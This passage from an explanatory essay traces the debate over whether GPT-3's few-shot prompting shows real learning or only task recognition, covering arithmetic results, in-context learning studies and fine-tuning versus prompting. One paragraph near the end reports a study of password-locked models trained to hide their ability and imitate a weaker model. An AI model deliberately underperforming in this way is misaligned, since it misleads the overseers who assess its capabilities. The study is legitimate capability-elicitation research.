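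The results on reversed words, however, suggest that examples could not teach GPT-3 an operation it was unable to carry out already. A person grasps the rule from one example, but GPT-3 got fewer than one word in 200 right after reading 100 of them, and the smaller models did no better.

### The arithmetic results

The dispute was mainly about arithmetic. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each type and gave credit only for exact answers. The last column of the table shows how much of GPT-3's total gain from examples came with the first example.

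| Problem | No examples | One | 50 | Share of gain from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 69% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 68% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 66% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 47% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 34% |
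| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 33% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 33% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 81% |
| Two operations on three single digits | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 39% |

The two largest models were much better at addition than the others. On two-digit addition with 50 examples, the eight models scored 2.0, 4.1, 3.5, 4.5, 8.9, 11.9, 55.5 and 100%, from smallest to largest. On three-digit addition, the six smallest models scored below 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, and GPT-3 scored 80.4%.

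To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to its arithmetic tests, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems, written with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. The search makes it implausible that GPT-3 had memorised whole problems. The missed carries are weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

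One result in the appendix fits neither account well. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of two-digit additions right with one example but only 55.5% with 50, a drop of about 12 standard errors. The models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters also did worse with 50 examples than with one. If the model was learning addition from the examples, 49 more should not have hurt. They also should not have hurt if it was only recognising the task, because 50 sums identify addition at least as clearly as one.

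### nostalgebraist's dilemma

nostalgebraist thought these experiments were "insufficiently theorized". He was willing to assume that GPT-3 really worked out the sums. In that case, he argued, it could be doing one of two things, or some of each.

GPT-3 might have built a model of ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text and be applying that. If so, the examples in the prompt should hardly matter, because a system that can only do ordinary addition already depends on the plus sign having its usual meaning. Arithmetic would then be a poor demonstration of few-shot learning.

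GPT-3 might instead have a general ability to infer the rules of an abstract system from examples, with ordinary arithmetic as one case among many. The examples would then matter a great deal, because they would define the symbols. Such a model could also learn fake arithmetics in which plus and minus mean something else. He called this possibility "wild" because it would be a kind of general intelligence that does not depend on language. If OpenAI's researchers believed they had found it, he could not see why they had not said so prominently.

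He guessed that they meant something milder, that the model learns how to add in training and uses the examples to recognise that the text now calls for addition. He did not object to this task-location view in general, but he thought arithmetic was a terrible way to test it, because nobody who can add needs 50 examples to see that the task is addition. He asked what the fiftieth example could convey that the first 49 had not, except to rule out a perverse system that agrees with addition 98% of the time.

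The table shows that he was right about two-digit addition, where one example produced almost all of the improvement. On five-digit addition, though, two thirds of the improvement came after the first example, so the later examples helped too.

A language model is trained to predict what a writer will put next, including the writer's mistakes. In a 2021 essay, nostalgebraist argued that much of this job is working out which abilities not to show. A page of 50 correct sums is more likely than a page with one to come from somebody careful, so the model has more reason to continue with a correct answer. This suggests that further examples might help even after the operation is obvious, by showing that the answers are reliable. That would explain why hard sums benefit from more examples, but the published scores are also consistent with the model getting better at adding.

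### The replies, and a test

Several commenters thought GPT-3 had a real general ability to learn from examples. One called it "almost certain" because GPT-3's parameters stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so any improvement from examples has to happen during the reading. The commenter added that examples helped even on four- and five-digit sums, where the model had started close to zero. The hardest sums benefited most in relative terms, with the score on five-digit addition rising 13-fold, but the biggest gains in percentage points were on three-digit sums, which GPT-3 could already do a third to a half of the time.

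In any case, the argument doesn't settle the question, because the task-location view also predicts improvement during reading. GPT-3 translated French better after a few dozen examples too, and nobody in the thread thought it had learned French from them.

Another reader argued that a general reasoning ability was the simplest single explanation for GPT-3's success at sums, analogies and invented words. This reader suggested that humans may overrate the difficulty of general reasoning because it is so useful to them, but that evolution did not produce abilities in order of usefulness. The reader then asked whether any of GPT-3's answers were evidence against such an ability.

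In response, nostalgebraist described the experiment he would want to see first. Give the model examples from various made-up arithmetics and compare its scores with those on real arithmetic. If a general ability explained the real scores, he expected three signs:

- The scores on made-up arithmetic should be roughly comparable to those on real arithmetic, perhaps a little lower.
- They should be far above random guessing.
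- They should depend more on how simple the made-up system is than on how closely it resembles real arithmetic.

He did not count the invented words or the analogies because the test concerned systems unrelated to English, but he conceded that the word puzzles might be relevant.

The reader who had asked for evidence liked the idea and suggested defining a new symbol, such as @, by a list of results, but did not expect GPT-3 to do better than a ten-year-old. dxu objected that many people would fail. IQ tests often include puzzles that involve inferring an unfamiliar operation from a few cases because they are hard, and few would say that everyone who fails them lacks general reasoning.

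dxu was right that failure would not prove the absence of reasoning. But nostalgebraist had proposed the test to explain a particular result, GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition. If the model had achieved that by inferring the rules from examples, it should be able to infer other rules of similar difficulty. If it could not, its skill at real addition probably came from training.

### Prompts that do without examples

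The first experiments on the question came from people trying to write better prompts. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) coined the term "task location" and made the standard argument for it. They reasoned that removing the examples should hurt performance if the examples teach the task, but that a clear description should work just as well if the examples only identify it.

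They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models in OpenAI's API, Babbage and Curie. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translator's. One prompt labelled the source text "French:" and the space for the answer "English:". Another introduced the answer as the flawless work of a masterful French translator.

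| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with two labels and no examples produced better translations than OpenAI's format with ten examples, and adding ten examples to the labels barely improved the results. Adding only one example made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so some of the example's meaning appeared in the next translation.

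Reynolds and McDonell's evidence is narrower than their general claim. On Babbage, the prompts with plain labels scored below OpenAI's ten-example prompt, and only the "masterful translator" prompt scored above it. No prompt reached the score of 38.3 that OpenAI had reported for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, a result Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce within the API's limits. The only task they described in detail was the one most favourable to their view, since ten sentences are too few to teach anyone French. They also reported that simple reformatting of the prompts improved many of the GPT-3 paper's worst zero-shot results, especially in question answering.

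The pseudonymous researcher janus continued this work in the blog post *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*, which nostalgebraist summarised enthusiastically in his 2021 essay. janus noticed that when a zero-shot translation failed, the model often printed an empty line or repeated the French. An average BLEU score cannot distinguish a model that translates everything badly from one that translates well but often produces no translation, and janus's results suggested that GPT-3 was the second kind. Examples made the model more likely to produce a translation but did not make the translations much better.

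janus also compared zero-shot prompts with a control prompt that gave no information about the task. Larger models got a greater share of their eventual few-shot score from the bare request, and a smaller share from the examples. This complicates the GPT-3 paper's central claim that larger models gain more from examples. They do, but they also need the examples less. nostalgebraist compared it to praising a friend's sharp hearing on the grounds that, if she misses something the first time, she always catches it when you repeat it.

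A later result from janus is harder to dismiss as peculiar to translation, because the task was sorting lists of five integers. GPT-3 sorted them correctly 28% of the time with a plain description, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt formatted like Python documentation. That prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the ability was already in the parameters, and a familiar style of text elicited it better than ten examples did. Even so, janus still thought that GPT-3 could learn from a prompt, and considered that description misleading mainly for tasks like translation.

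### Examples with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues tested more directly what examples contribute. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tried this on six language models, including GPT-3, across a wide range of classification and multiple-choice tests. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

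Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source, or the labels with random English words, did more damage, lowering some models' scores by up to 16 points. The examples evidently showed the models what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed, while the pairing of each text with its answer contributed little. This is the strongest evidence so far for task location. But the tests used familiar tasks such as judging sentiment, which a model can do without learning from the pairings, and randomly chosen answers contain no alternative rule for it to learn.

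*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples that followed a reversed rule, with every good review labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, while large ones followed the examples. One of the largest was a descendant of GPT-3 trained on computer code. Its accuracy, measured against the true labels, dropped from about 90% to under 25% because it was applying the reversed rule. Large models also did better than small ones when meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the real ones.

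A model that had only recognised the familiar task would have kept labelling the reviews correctly. The large models instead learned a rule from the prompt, even though it contradicted the usual meaning of the labels. But the rule was a simple change to something they could already do, because a model that can tell good reviews from bad only has to swap the two labels.

### Learning a function from nothing but examples

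Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford removed prior knowledge from the question by training transformers that had never read any language. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each training sequence listed points x and the values f(x) of a hidden function, a new one for every sequence. In the simplest case the function was linear,

f(x) = w · x

where x and w are lists of 20 numbers. After training, the researchers gave the network examples from functions it had not seen. It predicted new values almost as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line, and like least squares it needed about 20 examples to pin down the 20 unknown numbers. The same approach worked for decision trees and small neural networks.

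So the transformer architecture allows a model to learn a new function from its prompt without any change to its parameters, and the twentieth example can matter as much as the second. But Garg and colleagues trained their networks on this kind of problem, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web text, so the experiment cannot show how much of this ability GPT-3 acquired.

It also makes the contrast between learning and locating less clear. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had proposed, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), that a model treats the task as an unknown and uses the prompt to narrow it down. For a fixed list of possible tasks, the idea amounts to

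p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over every task the model can represent. Each example makes some tasks more probable and others less. If the list contains a few dozen familiar activities such as translating and summarising, this is task location. If it contains every linear function of 20 numbers, the sum becomes an integral and the same calculation is what a statistician would call learning. The disagreement about GPT-3 then turns on how rich its stock of possible tasks was, and that was what nostalgebraist's made-up arithmetics were meant to measure.

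### Arithmetic with the rules changed

Later studies cast doubt on whether language models have a general grasp of arithmetic. A model that understood multiplication should be about as accurate with 23 as with 24, even if 24 appeared more often in its training text. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using models whose training text is public so they could count how often each number appeared. The models did much better on problems with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth.

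*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced language models' arithmetic to a sparse set of neurons. Each responds to a particular pattern in the numbers, and a correct answer depends on many of them together. The study calls this mechanism, which develops steadily over training, a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising answers and following a general method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found a more orderly process in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, where information about the structure of the sum, the carries and the final digits becomes readable at different layers. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, and sometimes gave different answers for A + B and B + A.

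*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to nostalgebraist's third sign. It tested whether GPT-4 and other models could add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so 388 + 1 = 400. The rules are as simple as in base 10, so a model that reasoned from them should do about as well in any base. The models did considerably worse outside base 10. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses. Familiarity predicted success better than simplicity did, which is the opposite of what a general ability should produce.

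This differed slightly from his test, because the prompts named the base instead of leaving the model to discover it. When Wu and colleagues added solved examples, the gap narrowed but did not close. Even thorough training on a new base may not teach a model a general rule. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on base-9 addition but left out a block of neighbouring problems, and the model then failed on that block. It seemed to rely on nearby sums, and to misjudge which sums were nearby by measuring the distance in base 10. The numbers 388 and 400, for example, are 12 apart in base 10 but only 1 apart in base 9.

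### Off-by-one addition

The closest experiment to the one nostalgebraist described came five years later. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six language models sums with every answer one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. A model that only recognised addition would answer 6, while one that had learned the new rule would answer 7.

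They ran 100 tests with up to 32 examples each and numbers up to 999, and kept the correct answer out of the examples so that a model could not succeed by copying. All six models learned the rule to some degree and improved with more examples. The two best, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion, were almost perfect with eight examples.

Ye and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They ran it on normal sums and on off-by-one sums, and copied internal signals from the normal run into the off-by-one run, one attention head at a time. (Attention heads are parallel units in a transformer that move information between tokens.) If copying a head's signal moved the answer from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped produce the extra one.

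They found three groups of heads, which appear to work as follows. The early layers compute the ordinary sum, so at "1 + 1 =" the model predicts 2. When the next token turns out to be 3, one group of heads detects the discrepancy. At the new question, a second group retrieves that discrepancy from the examples and adds it to the ordinary answer. A third group, in the last two layers, combines the results into the output. The arrangement resembles the induction head, a simpler circuit that researchers had already found in language models. An induction head predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. The circuit here carries forward an operation, "add one", rather than a word.

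Two further experiments support this account. With 16 examples of single-digit sums, Gemma-2 got 86% of the off-by-one answers right. When the researchers disabled the six main heads in the second group, the score fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads had almost no effect. When they inserted the output of the six main heads into a prompt where the model only had to repeat a number, x, it began to favour the next number up. Each head supplied a different part of the operation. One raised the probability of x + 1, another lowered that of x − 1, and another favoured all digits larger than x.

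The result supports the believers on two of the three signs. The best models did nearly as well as on normal sums, and far better than chance. The third sign remains open because "add one to the answer" is both very simple and very close to real arithmetic, and we can't tell which of the two mattered. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in base-8 addition and in a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, but those tasks are also close to things that models already do.

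nostalgebraist had offered a choice between applying real arithmetic and inferring an arbitrary system from scratch. Gemma-2 does neither. It computes the real sum, notices that the examples disagree with it by a constant amount, and corrects for that. The examples do teach it something, and four of them are not enough: with four, it got only 33% right. But what it learns is a modification of a skill it already has.

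This shows that dxu's side was right on the narrow point that a language model can learn a rule from its prompt. But nostalgebraist was also right that GPT-3's score on ordinary sums could not show this ability, although some commenters thought it did. The evidence also doesn't suggest that the ability needs enormous scale, since the models that learned off-by-one addition had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, though they had trained on far more text.

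Models that write out their reasoning before answering could in principle check a proposed rule against each example, which GPT-3 could not do when it answered immediately. Researchers have still found ways to confuse these models. *Semantic Deception: When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) placed additions in contexts with increasingly misleading associations, to test whether a model could ignore the associations and add. However, that experiment tests whether models can resist distraction, and a model that is easily distracted might still be good at inferring new rules.

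### More examples than GPT-3 could read

In 2020 one commenter wondered whether 500 examples would let GPT-3 master four-digit sums, but noted that they would not fit in its context window. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read a million tokens, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested it with hundreds or thousands of examples. Performance often kept improving well beyond the number of examples that would fit in a GPT-3 prompt. With enough examples, the model could override associations from its training, such as the usual meanings of sentiment labels, and learn numerical functions with many inputs. If the examples only helped the model recognise the task, it is hard to see why hundreds more would keep improving its performance.

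Translation was the best case for task location, but there too the answer depended on the language. In his 2021 essay, nostalgebraist found it absurd that a model could learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, and he was right about French, because the training data already contained a great deal of it. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes a trial with Kalamang, a language of New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The researchers put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt. Gemini, which could barely translate Kalamang without these materials, then translated English into it about as well as a person who had studied them.

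## Prompting against fine-tuning, as a test and as a tool

Almost everything the two sides knew about GPT-3 in 2020 came from prompts. nostalgebraist thought prompting was a poor way to measure what a language model can do and a poor way to get useful work out of one. The LessWrong thread tended to treat these two objections as one. His argument about measurement has held up fairly well, but his forecast about practical use proved wrong within weeks.

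### Food at the end of the maze

In his 2021 essay, nostalgebraist pointed out that a prompt gives GPT-3 no incentive to answer correctly, unlike the food an experimenter puts at the end of a maze to test whether a mouse can solve it. GPT-3 predicts what people would write, including their mistakes, so a wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it has predicted a writer who lacks it.

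He used the name "ecological evaluation" for tests in which training directly rewards the right answer, which will probably reveal an ability if the model has it. He made the name up because he didn't know the usual one. He had two kinds of test in mind. In one, a researcher builds the language model into a system that learns by trial and error in a setting that involves text, and sees whether the system comes to rely on the model's knowledge. In the other, the researcher fine-tunes the model on labelled examples of the task.

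Fine-tuning might create the ability it is supposed to reveal, but nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much. Other researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a network's bias terms, the constants it adds to its intermediate results. He thought of this as turning up or down patterns the model could already recognise.

It puzzled him that the people who fine-tuned models mostly worked with small ones and wanted practical results, while those who cared about scale and what large models could do mostly relied on prompts.

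### Errors in both directions

He expected prompting to mislead in two opposite ways. A model may be able to do a task but fail to identify it from the prompt, so its score will be too low. But a larger model is usually better both at the task and at identifying what the prompt's writer wants. People tend to attribute the whole improvement to skill at the task, so they overestimate how much ability came from size.

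Prompting scores are also hard to interpret because someone who tries a dozen phrasings is using their own knowledge of language to help the model, so the final score reflects both the person and the model. People also work harder on prompts for the newest and largest model. nostalgebraist asked what the smallest GPT-2 might do if people put as much effort into prompting it as they were putting into GPT-3. He guessed not much, but nobody had checked.

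janus, whose prompting experiments he had praised, partly disagreed. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus accepted that most benchmarks were bad but argued that people who had spent a lot of time with GPT-3 understood it much better than researchers who had only read test results. janus also thought the existing ecological tests were far too limited to probe general intelligence. That is a fair objection to fine-tuning as a test, because it needs labelled examples, and so it can only measure abilities that somebody has already turned into a dataset.

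gwern had come to a similar view of prompts from the opposite side of the dispute. Taking samples from a model, he wrote in his account of his GPT-3 experiments, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A run of good answers shows that the model can do something, while a bad answer may only show that the prompt was bad. Word in Context, where GPT-3 went from guessing to 60% with a better prompt, is a good example.

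gwern used this point to defend GPT-3, since it meant that the paper's low scores were no evidence of a limit. nostalgebraist used it against the paper, because if low scores meant so little, OpenAI had spent most of its effort on measurements that could not show what the model was capable of. He could also apply the rule to small models. If a prompt can hide what GPT-3 knows, it can hide what GPT-2 knows, and then a better answer from GPT-3 doesn't show that size created the ability.

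Neither man could settle this with more prompts. They needed results from a fine-tuned GPT-3. At least one defender of scaling asked for this experiment in 2020, arguing that nobody should conclude anything from the paper's flat curves until someone had run it.

### The dilemma

nostalgebraist made the problem vivid by returning to BERT-Large. On most tasks, he wrote, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. (That is fair for the average, though the two differed widely on individual tasks.) He saw two possible explanations. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores could show, or all those extra parameters had added hardly any intelligence, which would be a dramatic failure of scaling. "No one knows," he concluded, "and no amount of prompting can tell you."

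He leaned towards the first explanation. He compared the paper to a report on a superintelligent alien that gave only its IQ score of about 100, from a test the alien took while drunk and playing eight games of chess.

A third explanation is that BERT-Large's score might reflect its far larger number of labelled examples, which would make it a poor basis for comparing the two models. nostalgebraist repeated his point about small training sets and added that, with enough effort, one could fine-tune BERT on as few as 10 to 100 examples. By then, other researchers had tried something very close to that.

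### Thirty-two examples and a small model

In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), Schick and Schütze gave a small model as many labelled examples as GPT-3 had received, 32 for each SuperGLUE task. They used ALBERT, a 223-million-parameter relative of BERT, and a method called pattern-exploiting training (PET), which rewrites each example as a sentence with a gap. To classify a restaurant review, for instance, PET adds "It was ___" and compares the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". They fine-tuned several copies of ALBERT with different phrasings, used these copies to label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, and trained a single final model on the newly labelled examples.

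PET scored 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test set and a repeated version scored 75.4, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. Training took a few hours on one graphics processor. Both versions scored at least about 14 points below the best model trained on the full datasets.

The lead over GPT-3 is uncertain. When Schick and Schütze drew other sets of 32 examples, the average on three of the tasks ranged from 63.2 to 68.0, and GPT-3's 65.4 falls inside that range. ALBERT also does more computation than its parameter count suggests. Its 12 layers share one set of weights, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 2.4 billion parameters. Still, a rough tie between GPT-3 and so small a model shows that labelled data does not fully explain BERT's score.

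The paper also made an early comparison of the two methods on one model. ALBERT could not read 32 examples at once, so Schick and Schütze switched to another model, XLNet. On the SuperGLUE task CB, XLNet got 56.3% right with the examples in its prompt and 88.7% when trained on the same examples with PET. On RTE, it got 49.5% with prompting, which is no better than guessing, and 60.4% with PET.

PET combines fine-tuning with prompts, so its results don't show that fine-tuning alone beats prompting. Fine-tuning ALBERT on the 32 examples without the sentences with gaps averaged 43.0 on three tasks where PET averaged 66.6. On Word in Context, PET scored 50.7, again about the same as guessing, while the best fully trained model scored 76.9. Thirty-two examples weren't enough for a fine-tuned ALBERT either, so GPT-3's most embarrassing result can't be blamed entirely on prompting or on reading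 from left to right.

### Prompts made of numbers

*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) led nostalgebraist to correct his essay. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so a prompt need not consist of real words. The paper's method, P-tuning, puts lists of numbers where the words of the prompt would go and trains them to improve the model's answers. For the SuperGLUE tests, Liu and colleagues trained the model's own parameters at the same time.

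They compared BERT-Large with GPT-2 Medium, which is almost the same size. The table gives average scores on the development sets of seven SuperGLUE tasks, with all the training data available.

| Method | BERT-Large (335 million) | GPT-2 medium (345 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no training | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a hand-written prompt | 73.1 | 74.9 |
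| P-tuning | 74.6 | 75.6 |

The results of ordinary fine-tuning fit the common belief that GPT models are bad at this kind of test, but the results of the other two kinds of training do not. Most of GPT-2's improvement came from adding a hand-written prompt during fine-tuning, and the trained numbers added another 0.7 points. nostalgebraist had estimated that a GPT-style model needed around 100 times the parameters to compete with BERT. These results suggest that such a model needed a better training format instead.

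They also sharpen his dilemma. GPT-3's few-shot scores on the same seven tasks average 70.9, so a GPT-2 model 500 times smaller beat it by nearly five points after training on the full datasets. Differences between BERT and GPT can't explain that. In an addendum of November 2021, nostalgebraist withdrew his claim that "no one knows", since there evidently was a good way to test GPT models by training them. He added that he knew of no similar results for a model as large as GPT-3.

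### GPT-3 after fine-tuning

Such results had in fact appeared earlier that year. *LoRA* (2021), a paper from Microsoft, is famous for a cheap method of fine-tuning, but it also reports what happened when its researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 itself. Full fine-tuning of a model this size is awkward, because each task requires its own copy of 175 billion parameters. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to some of the model's matrices:

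W′ = W + BA

W is one of GPT-3's 12,288 × 12,288 attention matrices. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r can be as small as 1. With r = 1, correcting two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers takes 2 × 192 × 12,288 numbers, or about 4.7 million.

The clearest results are for MNLI, in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy, and GPT-3 scored 40.6% with six examples in its prompt. The table shows its accuracy after training on different numbers of examples.

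| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Trained prompt vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| 10,000 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| 392,000 | 89.5 | 91.7 | 88.6 |

The prompted score alone would suggest that GPT-3 could barely do this task, but fine-tuning on a thousand examples brought it within six points of its best result. The paper compares the prompted score of 40.6 with the fine-tuned score of 89.5 to argue that large models still need fine-tuning, but the prompt had six examples and fine-tuning had 392,000. Even in the row for 100 examples, fine-tuning had many more than the prompt. The last column shows the answer to the question in nostalgebraist's addendum. Training only a prompt for GPT-3 worked well with plenty of data and very badly with little.

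On RTE, *LoRA* gives 69.0 for prompting, measured on the test set, and 85.4 for fine-tuning, measured on the development set. GPT-3's prompted score on the development set was 72.9, so the gap on that set is 12.5 points, not 16.4.

There is also some evidence that fine-tuning mostly brought out what GPT-3 had already learned. Adjusting only the bias terms gave 91.0 on MNLI, better than full fine-tuning, though it was 2.5 points worse than full fine-tuning at turning questions into database queries. This is the effect nostalgebraist had relied on, this time in GPT-3. Microsoft's researchers also found that the correction LoRA had learned in one of the middle layers strengthened directions that were present but not prominent in the original matrix, by a factor of about 20. They suggested that training amplifies features the model had learned but not emphasised, though one layer is thin support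 for a general account.

So GPT-3 had a lot of ability that few-shot prompting had not shown, and the first half of the dilemma was right. The second half is surprisingly hard to dismiss. Fine-tuned GPT-3 beat fine-tuned BERT-Large on RTE by about 10 points. But RoBERTa-Large, a better-trained relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, had already scored 90.2 on MNLI and 86.6 on RTE in 2019 (its RTE training started from a copy already trained on MNLI). On these two tests, GPT-3 was barely ahead of a model 500 times smaller, if at all. Scale may still have added ability that MNLI could not measure. *LoRA* describes GPT-3's MNLI score as comparable to the human baseline, so a more capable model had little room to score higher.

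### Checking the two biases

The published scores allow a rough check of whether prompting exaggerates the benefits of size. With 32 examples in the prompt, accuracy on RTE rose from 48.4% for the GPT-3 paper's 350-million-parameter model to 72.9% for GPT-3. With fine-tuning, it rose from 72.2% for GPT-2 medium to 85.4% for GPT-3. The prompted gain is almost twice as large, mainly because the small model does about as well as guessing until it is fine-tuned. This fits nostalgebraist's prediction, although the two small models had different training data and RTE is a small test. However, the relative fall in the error rate is about the same, nearly half, with either method.

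Another experiment by Liu and colleagues points the other way. They tested how many facts, such as people's birthplaces, they could extract from models without changing the models' parameters. With hand-written prompts, a model of 345 million parameters got 20.3% right, one of 1.5 billion got 22.8%, and one of 11 billion got 23.1%, so size seemed to make almost no difference. With trained prompts, the same models scored 46.5%, 54.4% and 64.2%. Some of that increase may come from learning which answers are common, since the prompts were trained on similar facts. But here a poor prompt concealed the benefit of scale. Prompting can distort a curve in either direction, so one can't correct the GPT-3 paper's graphs by shifting them up or down.

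Later research tested whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, using models whose abilities were known in advance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often restored the full ability. This supports nostalgebraist's preference for training over prompting as a way to find out what a model can do. A model that fails after fine-tuning may still have the ability, because the training may have been too short or the examples poor.

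### "Always be preferred"

Nostalgebraist was much less cautious in his practical forecast. In the comments on his 2020 post, he considered whether few-shot prompting looked promising as a tool for people and answered, "no, I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred." In his own work, spending a few days preparing a dataset for the exact problem worked better than anything he could do without one. Few-shot prompting would save those days, but he would have to spend time finding a good prompt, the results would usually be worse, and running the model would take vastly more computing power.

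In his later review, he admitted that OpenAI's API had "blindsided" him by offering few-shot prompting as a product. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and had read the paper's results as a way of illustrating the model's properties. He now saw that OpenAI "really meant it" and expected people to work with language models entirely by writing to them. When he reread the GPT-2 paper, he found that its researchers had meant it too.

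He had compared the methods as a specialist would, on one well-defined problem with time to collect data. Most people who might use a language model have neither a dataset nor the skill to train on one, and many of their requests come up only once. A single hosted model can serve all of them. Fine-tuning a separate copy of GPT-3 for each task also requires the provider to store 350 gigabytes per copy, at two bytes per parameter, whereas the LoRA corrections for one task can fit into about 35 megabytes. OpenAI mentioned training on a customer's own examples when it announced the API, but made fine-tuning of GPT-3 generally available only in December 2021.

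### Models trained to follow instructions

Prompting the original GPT-3 was an odd skill, however, because the model continued text, so a plain request might produce more requests of the same kind. In autumn 2021 two groups showed that fine-tuning could fix much of this for many tasks at once. Google fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 language datasets, each rewritten as instructions in ordinary English. The resulting model, FLAN, was tested on kinds of task left out of its training, and without any examples in the prompt it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The research collaboration BigScience did something similar with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, and its model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets.

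OpenAI went further with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to prompts, many of which came from API customers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second scored highly. This took about 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

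Human judges preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Users of the API noticed the change. In the same comment on the 2021 essay, janus wrote that OpenAI's instruction-trained models carried out one-line requests quite reliably, while the base models responded to most such requests chaotically. OpenAI applied much the same procedure to conversations to make ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

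This outcome fits neither side's expectations. People use language models by writing to them, as OpenAI had hoped and nostalgebraist had thought impractical. But these models have had extensive fine-tuning, which he had said would give better results. He wrongly assumed that each user would do the training for each task, whereas a few companies did it once for everybody. The scaling reading, which emphasized pretraining and size, also gave no reason to expect that a small amount of further training would make a 1.3-billion-parameter model more useful than one with 175 billion.

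Instruction training also rewards a model for attempting the task the user asked for, which makes it more likely to attempt the tasks in later prompts. A wrong answer from an instruction-trained model is therefore better evidence of inability than one from the original GPT-3, although the wording of the prompt can still matter.

### The same model and the same data

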